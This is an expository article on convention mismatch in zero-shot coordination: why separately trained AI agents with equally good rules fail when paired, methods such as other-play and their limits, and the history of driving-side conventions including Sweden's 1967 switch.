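# Convention mismatch in zero-shot coordination: why independently trained agents with equally good rules fail together

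## What a convention is and how two good ones can clash

Convention mismatch is a failure of cooperation in which every party follows a workable rule but the rules are incompatible. The standard example is two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road and must each pull over to get past. They pass safely if both pull to their own left or both pull to their own right. If one pulls left and the other right, they end up on the same side of the road and collide. Developers face the same problem when they pair artificial agents that learned a joint task separately. Each agent may do well with the partners it trained with but badly with a new one.

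Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, represents the drivers' meeting as a table. A safe pass is worth 1 to each driver, and a collision is worth 0. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Both drivers pulling left is an equilibrium, because if either one switches to the right, his payoff falls from 1 to 0. Both pulling right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two colliding combinations are not equilibria, because either driver could avoid the collision by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, both drivers toss a coin. If B pulls left with probability *q*, A's average payoff is *q* if he pulls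 left and 1 − *q* if he pulls right, so A is indifferent only when *q* is one half. Drivers who toss coins pass each other safely only half the time, which is worse for both than settling on either side. The payoffs don't favor one side over the other.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the parties do best by making matching choices and more than one match would work. Matching choices can be different actions. When a telephone line drops, the callers reconnect only if one rings back and the other waits. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Convention* (1969) that whether two actions count as the same depends on how they are described. Two callers who both follow the rule "ring back if you placed the original call" are doing the same thing under that description. Similarly, if the drivers both pull to their own left, they are following the same rule, but seen from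 above their cars go to opposite edges of the road.

Lewis also required at least two good combinations of actions that each party strictly prefers to anything he could get by deviating alone. This excludes games in which any mixture of the good combinations works just as well, because nobody needs to guess what the others will do. On the road, mixing driving on the left with driving on the right causes collisions, so drivers do need to guess which side others will choose.

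### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis was answering a puzzle about language. W. V. Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention, given that its speakers never met to agree on it and would have needed a language to do so. Lewis's reply was an account of convention that requires no agreement at all. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold:

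1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

The five must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on upwards.

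The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. Keeping left is a convention in Britain only because keeping right would also have worked. The second and fourth clauses still make it binding. Suppose a driver thinks the oncoming car will pull left with probability *p*. He avoids a collision with probability *p* if he pulls left and 1 − *p* if he pulls right, so left is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Where nearly everyone keeps left, *p* is close to 1, and even a driver who sees no merit in the left itself has a decisive reason to keep to it. That reason exists without laws or promises, though they can strengthen it.

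How sure a driver has to be depends on how bad it is to be wrong. In one of Lewis's tables, both players get 3 if they match on the first option and 1 if they match on the second. If A takes the first option and B the second, both get −26; if A takes the second and B the first, both get 0. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B takes the first option. The first option is then better for A only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 0.9. Both players would prefer to match on the first option, but if A is only 80 per cent confident that B will take it, A does better to take the second.

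Confidence of this kind usually comes from precedent. Lewis argued that a person who has driven all over the United States and seen other drivers keep right may infer that an approaching stranger has seen much the same and will keep right too. The inference is good, but it only supports a conclusion about drivers in the United States. Lewis's definition is also relative to a population. One population can satisfy all five clauses by keeping left and another by keeping right, and experience within either one doesn't prepare its members to meet drivers from the other. When two such drivers meet, they end up in one of the colliding cells of the table, even though each has correctly followed their own population's convention.

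Lewis's account is still "arguably" the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), though critics have disputed almost every clause. Tyler Burge's objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the most relevant to artificial agents. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with similar effort and it would have served them as well. On this view, a convention's arbitrariness depends on the situation, and the participants need not be aware of it. An agent that has only met one kind of partner is in much the same position as Burge's speakers.

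Machine-learning researchers tend to keep the structure of Lewis's account and leave out the psychology. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) identifies his self-sustaining regularity with what agents acquire when they train together. *ConventionPlay* (2026) goes further and treats a convention as a set of decision rules, any two of which earn a high score when paired. An adaptable rule can then belong to several conventions at once. For example, a driver who watches which way the other car is drifting and does the same can follow both the keep-left and keep-right conventions. Under this definition, saying that an agent "expects" its partner to keep left can simply mean that its rule works only with partners who do.

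In a further criticism that the encyclopedia also summarises, Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. If a fraction *s* of separate groups settles on the left and the rest on the right, two groups picked at random agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². An even split gives a probability of one half, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.82. An alternative convention can therefore exist without making mismatch likely, because mismatch also depends on how prone separate groups are to settle on different conventions.

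### Focal points

People sometimes coordinate without a precedent. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked pairs of people to make matching choices without communicating, and they often succeeded by picking whatever option stood out, which is called a focal point. In one trial he gave people a map and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map. Seven out of eight chose the bridge, according to Brian D. Colwell's blog, which also quotes Schelling's description of each party as looking for an "expectation of what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

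An option can be focal without being better than the others. It only has to be unique in some way that the parties notice and expect each other to notice, and Lewis observed that even a uniquely bad option will work. He regarded precedent as another source of prominence, since a solution stands out if the parties used it last time.

Focal points are an imperfect aid to coordination. When Schelling asked two groups of 22 people to name heads or tails, 16 in one group and 15 in the other said heads. Pairing people from the two groups at random would produce a match only about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for coin tossing. The parties must also find the same things prominent. If a driver from France keeps to the right and a driver from Japan keeps to the left, each follows an obvious focal point and they collide. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues,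 2020) sets aside focal points of this kind because they depend on labels whose meaning the parties already share, and separately built agents may share none.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

An artificial agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each agent in the task. The return is the total reward the agents collect, usually with later rewards weighted less, and *J* denotes the average return of a pair of policies. In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, it is tested with a partner from a separate training run or a separate developer.

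Hu and colleagues coined the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating with such a partner at the first meeting. Both sides know the game but build their agents separately, without agreeing on a strategy, and the agents then play together once. They have no time to study their partner and adjust, unlike in ad-hoc teamwork, where an agent learns about its teammates as it plays. The developers may agree in advance on a general training method, provided it is not tailored to the particular game. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play as such a method. Their motivating example was cars from several manufacturers that meet in traffic situations none of them has seen before.

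The usual measure is the cross-play score. In a task with two roles, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it for agents A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ [ *J*(A in role 1, B in role 2) + *J*(B in role 1, A in role 2) ]

Suppose one agent always pulls left, another always pulls right, and both drivers receive the return shown in the table. Each agent earns 1 when paired with its copy, which is a perfect self-play score. In cross-play, the left agent in role 1 and the right agent in role 2 collide, for a return of 0, and they collide again when the roles are swapped. The cross-play score is ½(0 + 0) = 0, the lowest the table allows, even though no self-play test could have found a fault in either agent.

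Averaging over both roles matters more when the roles call for different actions. Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, with the northern car in role 1. One developer's agents let the northern car go first, and another's let the southern car go first. If the first developer's agent drives the northern car and the second's drives the southern car, both enter the bridge and crash, but if the agents swap cars, both wait. A test of only one arrangement would miss either the crash or the standstill.

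With more than two training runs, researchers put every pairing into a grid. Wolski and colleagues take the average of the diagonal, where each policy meets its own training partner, as the self-play score, and the average of all the other cells as the cross-play score. If two of four runs learn to pull left and the other two learn to pull right, the diagonal averages 1. The other twelve cells contain four matches and eight collisions, so the cross-play average is one third. Each pair scores either 1 or 0, which the average alone does not show.

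Conventions can govern signals as well as movement. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light to a partner, who must guess the animal. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes, and either earns the full 10 points if both players use it. If the sender uses one and the guesser the other, every guess is wrong and loses 10 points. Drivers who must clear a path for an ambulance face the same kind of choice, which is used in an experiment with fine-tuned language models (existing models trained further on a small, specialised set of examples).

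### Incompetence and conflict of interest

Two agents can also fail together through incompetence. A driver who cannot steer will crash whatever the other driver does, so changing the convention won't help. To guard against this, Wolski and colleagues discarded the 11 of their 22 training set-ups whose agents scored poorly in self-play. This check is sensible because an agent that does well with its own partners can do the task with someone.

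In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. They list convention mismatch under miscoordination, as "incompatible strategies". A variant of the driving table shows the difference. Two friends want to dine together, but one gets 2 from the first restaurant and 1 from the second, while the other's payoffs are reversed. Eating apart gives both 0. There are again two equilibria, but the friends disagree about which is better. If they could talk beforehand, they would have something to bargain over, whereas the two drivers could quickly agree on either side because neither has a preference.

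Agents in a coordination problem can have partly conflicting interests. Lewis, following Schelling, placed games on a range from pure conflict to pure coordination and counted a case as a coordination problem as long as common interest predominated. A driver whose car has its wheel on the right may slightly prefer to keep left, but this preference is trivial compared with avoiding a collision. Much of the research on zero-shot coordination excludes conflicts of interest by giving all agents one shared reward.

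When agents share a reward and score well in self-play, then, a low cross-play score suggests a convention mismatch but does not prove it. Agents that train together adapt to each other, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that play with a new partner follows a different course from the one optimised in training. An agent may therefore fail because it faces a situation it never practised, rather than because its partner follows a different convention. This cannot happen in the driving game, which has only one move. In a game with many moves, telling the two causes apart requires looking at what the agents did as well as their scores.

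## Theory: why several equally good conventions make coordination fragile

### How often conventions match by chance

Suppose two developers separately train agents for a task with *N* equally good conventions, and each training run is equally likely to end in any of them. The two agents learn the same convention with probability 1/*N*, so they match half the time with two conventions and one time in ten with ten. Each additional convention makes coordination harder for agents trained separately, but not for agents trained together.

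Most joint tasks need several conventions at once. Two drivers may have to agree on which side to keep to, who goes first at a narrow bridge, who reverses in a lane too tight for both, whether flashed headlights mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", and whether a car turning across traffic waits. If each of *K* conventions has two equally good options, and training settles each one independently, two agents agree on all of them with probability 1/2^*K*. For five conventions, that is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

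The same two agents still agree on half of the questions on average, so their loss depends on how the task combines rewards. If each match is rewarded separately, they get half of the maximum reward. If a single clash ruins the whole task, they succeed 3 per cent of the time. Even if nine runs in ten favor the same answer to each question, the chance of matching is 0.82 on one question but only 0.82⁵, or 0.37, on all five.

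Agreement also becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. If *M* agents from different developers each follow one of *N* conventions, chosen independently and with equal probability, the probability that they all follow the same one is 1/*N*^(*M*−1). With two possible priority rules, four cars from four manufacturers at a crossroads would all follow the same rule one time in eight.

These figures describe newly trained agents. Once conventions have spread through a population, the clash rate depends on how many members follow each one. Suppose a share *x* of drivers keep right, the rest keep left, and drivers meet at random. The first driver keeps right and the second keeps left with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the probability of a clash is 2*x*(1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.1, 18 per cent of encounters are clashes, and the figure peaks at 50 per cent when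 the population splits evenly.

Every clash involves one driver from each group, so drivers in the smaller group clash more often. At *x* = 0.1, minority drivers clash in 90 per cent of their encounters and majority drivers in 10 per cent. At *x* = 0.01, fewer than 2 per cent of all encounters are clashes, but minority drivers clash in 99 per cent of theirs. The overall clash rate can therefore be low even when a newcomer fails in nearly every encounter.

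The same imbalance pushes a mixed population towards uniformity. A minority driver who switches sides cuts his clash rate from 90 per cent to about 10. Near an even split, switching gains a driver almost nothing. The formula assumes that drivers meet at random. Two islands with opposite driving rules, for example, have no clashes until a bridge connects them.

### When to follow a convention and when to play safe

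A driver who is unsure of the other driver's convention can sometimes stop and let him pass. Such a safe fallback earns less than successful coordination but doesn't depend on the partner's convention. Let a match be worth *s*, a mismatch *m* and the fallback *f*, with *s* greater than *f* and *f* greater than *m*. If the partner's choice matches with probability *p*, following the convention earns *ps* + (1 − *p*)*m* on average. This is more than *f* only when

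*p* > (*f* − *m*) / (*s* − *m*)

Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road. Passing without slowing is worth 10 to each driver. Pulling onto the verge and waiting takes a little time, so it is worth 8, and a collision is worth −90. Driving on is better than waiting only if a driver's confidence in the other's convention is above (8 + 90)/(10 + 90), or 0.98. A driver who is 95 per cent sure should therefore wait, because driving on would be worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. If a collision would only scrape a mirror and was worth −10, the threshold would drop to 0.9 and the same driver should drive on.

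For agents whose developers have shared nothing, *p* is 1/*N*, and the formula shows when a gamble makes sense at all. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small example in which both players receive the number in the cell:

| | B: first action | B: second action | B: safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first action** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
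| **A: second action** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A: safe action** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here *s* is 2, *m* is −2 and *f* is 1, so the threshold is three quarters. Strangers who gamble match only half the time and get 0 on average, while they would get 1 by playing safe. If the partner plays safe, a player gets 1 whatever he does, so his decision depends only on what happens when the partner gambles.

Agents trained together through self-play don't learn to make this calculation. Once they have settled on the first action, each finds that the other always matches, so in their experience *p* is 1. That is above any threshold the formula can give, and the safe action only loses a point. The rule they learn is wrong for a stranger, with whom *p* is one half. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid each other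 by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play would teach each pair to swerve one way or the other, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time, even though they could have slowed down.

Unlike the fallback in the table, real fallbacks usually have a value that depends on what others do. A car that stops just past a blind bend, for example, may be hit from behind. Some tasks also let agents avoid the coordination problem by giving up some reward for information. In one version of the cat-and-dog signalling game, Forkel and colleagues let the sender show the animal to the guesser in exchange for a lower reward.

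### Why zero-sum games do not have this problem

Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker. With two players, these are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games can also have many equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one each player has learned, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. It may earn more against an opponent who plays badly.

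Suppose instead that in the driving game B must give A one point whenever the two choose the same side, and nothing otherwise. B now wants to choose the opposite side from A. If A picks a side by tossing a coin, A receives half a point on average whatever B does. B can likewise keep A's average at half a point by tossing a coin, so neither needs to know anything about the other's training.

The general argument takes one line. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the amount B pays A when they use strategies *a* and *b*, and suppose that (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) are both equilibria. Then

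*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*′) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*′) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*)

The first and third steps hold because A cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, and the other two hold because B cannot reduce his payment by deviating from one. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities are equal. If A learns his half of one equilibrium and B learns his half of the other, the result is the same as if they had trained together.

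In the original driving game, B shares A's payoff, and the argument fails at the second step. If *a* and *b* are "pull left" and *a*′ and *b*′ are "pull right", the chain begins 1 ≥ 0 ≥ 1, which is false. B gains nothing from lowering A's payoff, so B's equilibrium choice does not guarantee A a minimum payoff in a mixed pairing.

Pulling left is thus part of an equilibrium worth 1 to each driver, but it guarantees a driver nothing. By tossing a coin, he can guarantee himself an expected payoff of one half, which is the best he can do. Unlike an agent for a zero-sum game, an agent for a coordination game cannot treat its training partner as a stand-in for any other player.

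### Other-play

One response is to change what training rewards, as Hu and colleagues do with other-play. They illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each receives its payoff, and otherwise they receive nothing. When all ten levers have a payoff of 1, the players can only guess, and they receive 0.1 on average.

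If one lever gives a reward of 0.9 while the other nine still give 1, self-play leads a pair of agents to one of the nine because their reward is higher. Agents from separate runs then match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one a player can identify without a label.

Other-play finds this answer by training an agent with partners who may have broken the tie differently. It relies on the task's symmetries, which are relabellings of actions or situations that leave the task and its rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards would change. Write Φ for the set of all symmetries, φ for one of them, and φ(π₂) for the second agent's policy after the relabelling. The two training objectives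 are then

self-play: maximise *J*(π₁, π₂)

other-play: maximise the average, over all φ in Φ, of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Other-play scores a plan by how well it works when the partner follows the same plan with the names changed. Suppose the plan is "both pull lever 3", where lever 3 pays 1. After a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that pay 1, so the plan is worth 1/9. Relabelling doesn't change the plan "both pull the 0.9 lever", so that plan is still worth 0.9.

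| Plan | Value in self-play | Value in other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both pull one particular 1-point lever | 1 | 0.11 |
| Each picks a 1-point lever at random | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid much less. Strangers who guess among the other nine levers get 1 only if they match, for an expected payoff of 1/9, so they should choose the odd lever if it pays anything more than that, even 0.12.

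Other-play alters each round of training. Before a round begins, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent. Each agent sees the situation relabelled by its own symmetry and chooses an action, which the program translates back into the original task. Training otherwise uses ordinary reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues ran the lever game with 30 random seeds. Other-play agents scored 0.9 both with their own partners and with strangers, while self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed with strangers. Other-play also improved play between separately trained agents in the card game Hanabi.

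Other-play does not help with the plain driving game, where the only symmetry besides leaving the labels unchanged is swapping left and right. A plan for both drivers to pull left is worth 1 when the partner keeps the labels and 0 when he swaps them, so its other-play value is one half. Every other plan, including tossing coins, has the same value because nothing distinguishes the two sides. If the game also has a safe action, other-play will choose it when it pays more than the gambles' other-play value. In the game with payoffs of 2, −2 and 1, either gamble has an other-play value of 0 and the safe action has a value of 1.

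Pulling the 0.9 lever earns nothing if the partner pulls another lever, so it is safe only if the partner has reasoned in the same way. An other-play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game earns 0 every time, which is worse than guessing among the nine. More generally, methods for zero-shot coordination avoid specialised conventions, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that they fail with partners who use them. The case for other-play therefore depends on developers agreeing to use it.

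The developer must also supply the list of symmetries. This is easy for ten levers but hard for a busy junction, where the camber of the road or a parked van may make left and right differ slightly. Forkel and colleagues note that the existing algorithm for finding symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some. The method is simple to adapt when the symmetry is obvious. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends it to agents with separate rewards who guess between two options, and uses the relabelling to stop them from favoring one guess without evidence.

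### Ties that other-play leaves unbroken

Hu and colleagues argued that if everyone uses other-play, nobody can do better by switching to another training method, and that no other shared method does better. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the argument, which assumes that other-play has a single best solution. To examine this they turned the informal problem into a precise one, which they call the label-free coordination game:

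1. Each developer receives a copy of the same task in which the names of the agents, states, actions and observations have been shuffled at random.
2. Each developer applies a learning algorithm to that copy, trains a full team and keeps one agent from it.
3. The program translates the agents' actions back into the original names and lets the agents play together once.

An algorithm's score is its average return over all the shufflings when every developer uses it.

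The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, two agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. The agents have no way to tell the levers apart at first, so they must choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. If they fail to match, they can do no better than choose at random again. If they match, they can be sure of matching again in two ways. They can both repeat the lever they just pulled, or both switch to the other one.

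Both plans earn the same expected return if the two agents follow the same one. Half the time the agents match in both rounds, for a total of 2. The other half of the time they lose 1 in the first round and average 0 in the second. The expected return is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½. If one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a clash in the second, and the expected return falls to ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½.

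Other-play cannot distinguish between these plans, because each relabelling applies to the whole game. Swapping the levers' names throughout leaves both "repeat after a match" and "switch" unchanged. Agents therefore still need a convention for choosing between the plans, even though other-play was designed to remove conventions. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, 51 per cent of 320 other-play runs learned one plan and 49 per cent learned the other, and agents from different runs averaged −0.03 when paired.

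The difficulty arises partly because there are only two levers. With ten, "switch" no longer identifies a unique lever, so repeating is the only good plan. Adding options can therefore make a task easier for strangers if it leaves one choice with no equivalent, like the 0.9 lever.

Treutlein and colleagues repair the method by adding a tie-breaking function, which scores every candidate plan so that all developers can pick the highest-scoring one. Each developer trains several policies with other-play. A neural network with fixed random weights, identical for all developers, then scores each policy's typical sequences of play. Before scoring, the program rewrites each sequence to record only whether something is new or has occurred before, so that the names of levers don't affect the result. The developer keeps the policy with the highest average score.

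With this addition, other-play becomes optimal in the label-free game, and the experiment supports this. Average scores between agents from different runs rose from −0.03 with one candidate policy to 0.14 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.50, the theoretical maximum, with eight. More candidates help because a developer can only choose a policy that turned up in training. The chance that none of the candidates is of the preferred kind is 1 in 4 with two candidates and 1 in 256 with eight.

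This solves the formal problem, but Treutlein and colleagues found the solution unsatisfactory. They thought the sensible plan was to repeat what had just worked, as people naturally would, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried ranked repeating highest. Any of the 20 would do if everyone used the same one, so the choice of network is itself an arbitrary convention that developers have to share in advance. They concluded that the label-free game fails to capture what researchers want from zero-shot coordination. They proposed that developers should be free to share broad ideas about how to train agents, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that nobody has drawn that line precisely.

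Other-play recognises too few symmetries to settle on one plan in the ten-lever, two-round game. An older method for choosing among equilibria, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, recognises more symmetries because it allows the labels to change separately at each point in the game. This removes the tie, but it also rules out the good plans. Treutlein and colleagues show that the players then choose at random in both rounds, so a match in the first round doesn't help them coordinate in the second.

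A more recent approach by Forkel and colleagues needs no list of symmetries. During training, they add a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. They prove that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus brings every run to the same joint policy, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. This is a drawback in the two-lever, two-round game, where renaming the levers in the second round alone leaves all the rewards unchanged. A single policy common to every run must therefore give repeating and switching equal weight. Agents that train with near-random partners may also learn to avoid good plans that depend on a reliable partner, and Forkel and colleagues give examples where this prevents agents from learning the best symmetric policy.

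### What can break a symmetry

Agents that have never met can still coordinate if their options differ in a way both can observe, and if both draw the same conclusion from that difference without having trained together. The 0.9 lever meets both conditions because its payoff is part of the task, while a private habit of pulling the third lever meets neither.

A law can break a symmetry in the same way as the odd lever. If the driving game includes a fine of 0.1 for keeping left, two drivers who both keep left earn 0.9 each, while two who both keep right earn 1 each. Swapping left and right now changes the rewards, so it is no longer a symmetry, and other-play selects keeping right, provided training finds the best solution. In theory any fine is enough, even one too small to deter anyone, because it only has to make the two sides differ. Real drivers also have to believe that others know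 the law and obey it. With the threshold of 0.98 from the road example, a driver should rely on the law only if he expects more than 98 per cent of oncoming drivers to comply.

A sign can settle which convention to follow at one place, as a law does for a whole country. At a one-lane bridge, a sign giving priority to northbound traffic creates a difference between the two drivers' positions that both can see. The sign is useful only because its meaning is public. Two developers who consult the same highway code will interpret the sign identically, but two agents that learned its meaning by trial and error, each with its own partners, might not.

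If one car reaches the bridge first, the drivers have different roles even though their payoffs are the same. Game theorists call this an uncorrelated asymmetry. The drivers can use it to avoid both entering or both waiting, but it doesn't determine who should go. "The first to arrive goes first" and "the first to arrive gives way" would each work if everyone followed it. Drivers need something else to settle on one, such as a law or a difference in payoffs. For example, if the first car is already on the bridge, it would have to reverse to give way, so the two conventions are no longer equally good.

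Treutlein and colleagues built a three-round lever game in which this gap appears in training. One agent has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes it from the other. The agents can therefore recover from a failed first round if one changes lever and the other stays put, but nothing in the game determines which should move, so they need another convention. Combined with the choice to repeat or switch after a success, this gives four incompatible plans. Over 320 runs, the plans appeared in 44, 21, 19 and 16 per cent of them, so two randomly chosen runs would share a plan only about 30 per cent of the time.

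A rule based on arrival order also requires both drivers to agree on who arrived first. If they reach the bridge within half a second of each other, both may think they were first and enter. Given the payoffs in the road example, a driver who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this should wait, even if he is certain that the other driver follows the same rule.

Sometimes the feature that distinguishes one option from the others appears only during the encounter. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Each sees the cards in its own shuffled order and colors. Other-play rules out habits such as "always pick green" but gives the agents no reason to prefer any card, so they can only guess, which succeeds one time in five. The paper's method lets each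 agent observe which card the other is attending to before they choose. That card now differs from the other four, so the agents can settle on it.

Oncoming drivers can do something similar if one drifts to a side early enough for the other to see it and respond. But both may move at once and still block each other, like two people in a corridor. If each then picks a side at random until they can pass, each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, so the chance that they are still blocked after *k* attempts is 1/2^*k*, or about 3 per cent after five. This works well for pedestrians, who lose only a second on each failed attempt, but drivers at speed may collide on the first.

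## Observations from roads: driving sides, rules for emergency vehicles and driverless cars

### How countries came to differ

Traffic keeps right in 165 countries and territories and left in 75, which hold about a third of the world's people. Two countries or territories picked at random drive on the same side about 57 per cent of the time. In 1919 the figure was only half, because they were split evenly, 104 to 104. But countries don't choose independently of their neighbors, so most drivers never meet anyone with the opposite habit. In the Americas, drivers have to change sides at only one land border, a bridge between Guyana and Brazil, where the road layout carries each lane to the other side so that drivers don't have to decide anything.

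Nobody knows for certain why the habits diverged. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, a 1968 account for American highway engineers, suspected the cause was the design of horse-drawn vehicles. A coachman who sat on the coach kept left, while a postilion, who rode one of the horses, kept right. Saxony passed a law on the matter in 1736 and England in 1756. If Baldwin was right, a small difference in equipment settled the choice between two equally good sides, and the conventions remained after the equipment went out of use.

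### Sweden, 1967

Sweden still drove on the left in the 1960s, although its neighbors on the European mainland drove on the right. In 1955, 83 per cent of voters rejected a change, but parliament approved one in 1963 by almost six to one. One reason was cross-border traffic, which officials expected to grow from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to between 15 and 20 million in 1970. Crashes of Swedish cars abroad and of foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings, and officials assumed the difference in rules was to blame.

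That would be direct evidence of convention mismatch, but mismatch alone doesn't explain why crashes grew faster than crossings. The rules differed by the same amount throughout, so if each crossing carried a constant risk of confusion, crashes would have grown in proportion to crossings. Something else must have raised the risk per trip. Heavier traffic could have made each lapse more dangerous, since a car on the wrong side of an empty road has no oncoming traffic to hit. Longer journeys or less experienced drivers could also have raised the risk.

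Waiting had made the change more expensive. Officials estimated the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million, or about $120 million, for 1967. Inflation explains part of the rise, but Sweden also had far more vehicles and roads to convert. Slightly more than half the money went on vehicles, especially buses, whose doors opened on the wrong side for right-hand traffic.

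A gradual change would have put drivers who had switched sides in the path of drivers who had not, so the Swedish government switched everyone at once. It stopped traffic early on Sunday 3 September 1967, for five hours in most of the country and for 28 in Stockholm. According to Popular Science, drivers still on the road had to stop at 4.50 a.m., cross to the right-hand side and wait ten minutes before driving on.

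Road crews had to prepare for the new rule while drivers still followed the old one. They painted white markings for right-hand traffic beside the yellow ones for left-hand traffic, and drivers switched from the yellow to the white on the day of the change. Until then, crews also kept many new signs covered and left some painted arrows without heads. Baldwin put the number of new or replaced signs at about 220,000. That day, drivers at junctions also had to start yielding to vehicles on their right instead of their left. A driver who remembered only one of the two changes could still cause a collision.

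Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, every household received a 32-page pamphlet, and a song telling listeners to keep right reached number five in the Swedish charts. A driver who heard the song on the radio knew that everyone else was hearing it too. Lewis required this kind of common knowledge for a convention, and it mattered more than usual on the first morning because nobody had a precedent to follow.

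The planners decided not to let drivers practise beforehand, because learning a second convention had made people worse at their first. In simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back to left made more mistakes than drivers who had never tried driving on the right. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad and come home suggested the same effect.

On the day of the change, Swedes reported 157 accidents, few of them serious. Baldwin found that over the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and the total number of accidents was about average. Injury accidents involving bicycles and mopeds were more common than usual in the first few weeks. People still made mistakes. An official survey found that the average driver had driven on the left by mistake at least once, and in late October about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way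 first as before the change.

A country with two million vehicles must therefore have had a great many lapses, nearly all of them harmless. Christina Rudin-Brown, a specialist in how people adapt to safety measures, told Popular Science that a driver on the wrong side would at least be facing drivers who might expect it. Drivers who are unsure what others will do have good reason to choose a safe action, which on a road usually means slowing down. The government encouraged this by cutting speed limits, including from 50 to 40 km/h in towns. It also posted nearly 150,000 volunteers at busy crossings to remind pedestrians which way to look.

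Annual deaths are harder to interpret. The International Transport Forum gives 1,313 road deaths for both 1965 and 1966, the highest on record. Popular Science gives 1,077 for 1967, which is 236 (18 per cent) fewer. But Sweden drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967. At the old rate, and with deaths spread evenly over the year, about 438 people would have died in those months. The switch could explain the whole drop only if it more than halved deaths in those months, so some of the improvement probably came earlier in the year. Total deaths later crept back up, although deaths per car continued to fall.

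Even a lasting improvement need not come from fewer mismatches. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, almost all its cars already had the steering wheel on the left. This suits right-hand traffic because the driver sits near the middle of the road and can see past the vehicle in front. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, used the switch to estimate the danger of having the wheel on the wrong side. After 1967, Sweden and the European countries he compared it with drove on the same side in the same kind of car, so he matched Sweden's accident figures from those years with figures from the other countries. He then used the match to estimate what Sweden's figures would have been before 1967 if it had already driven on the right.

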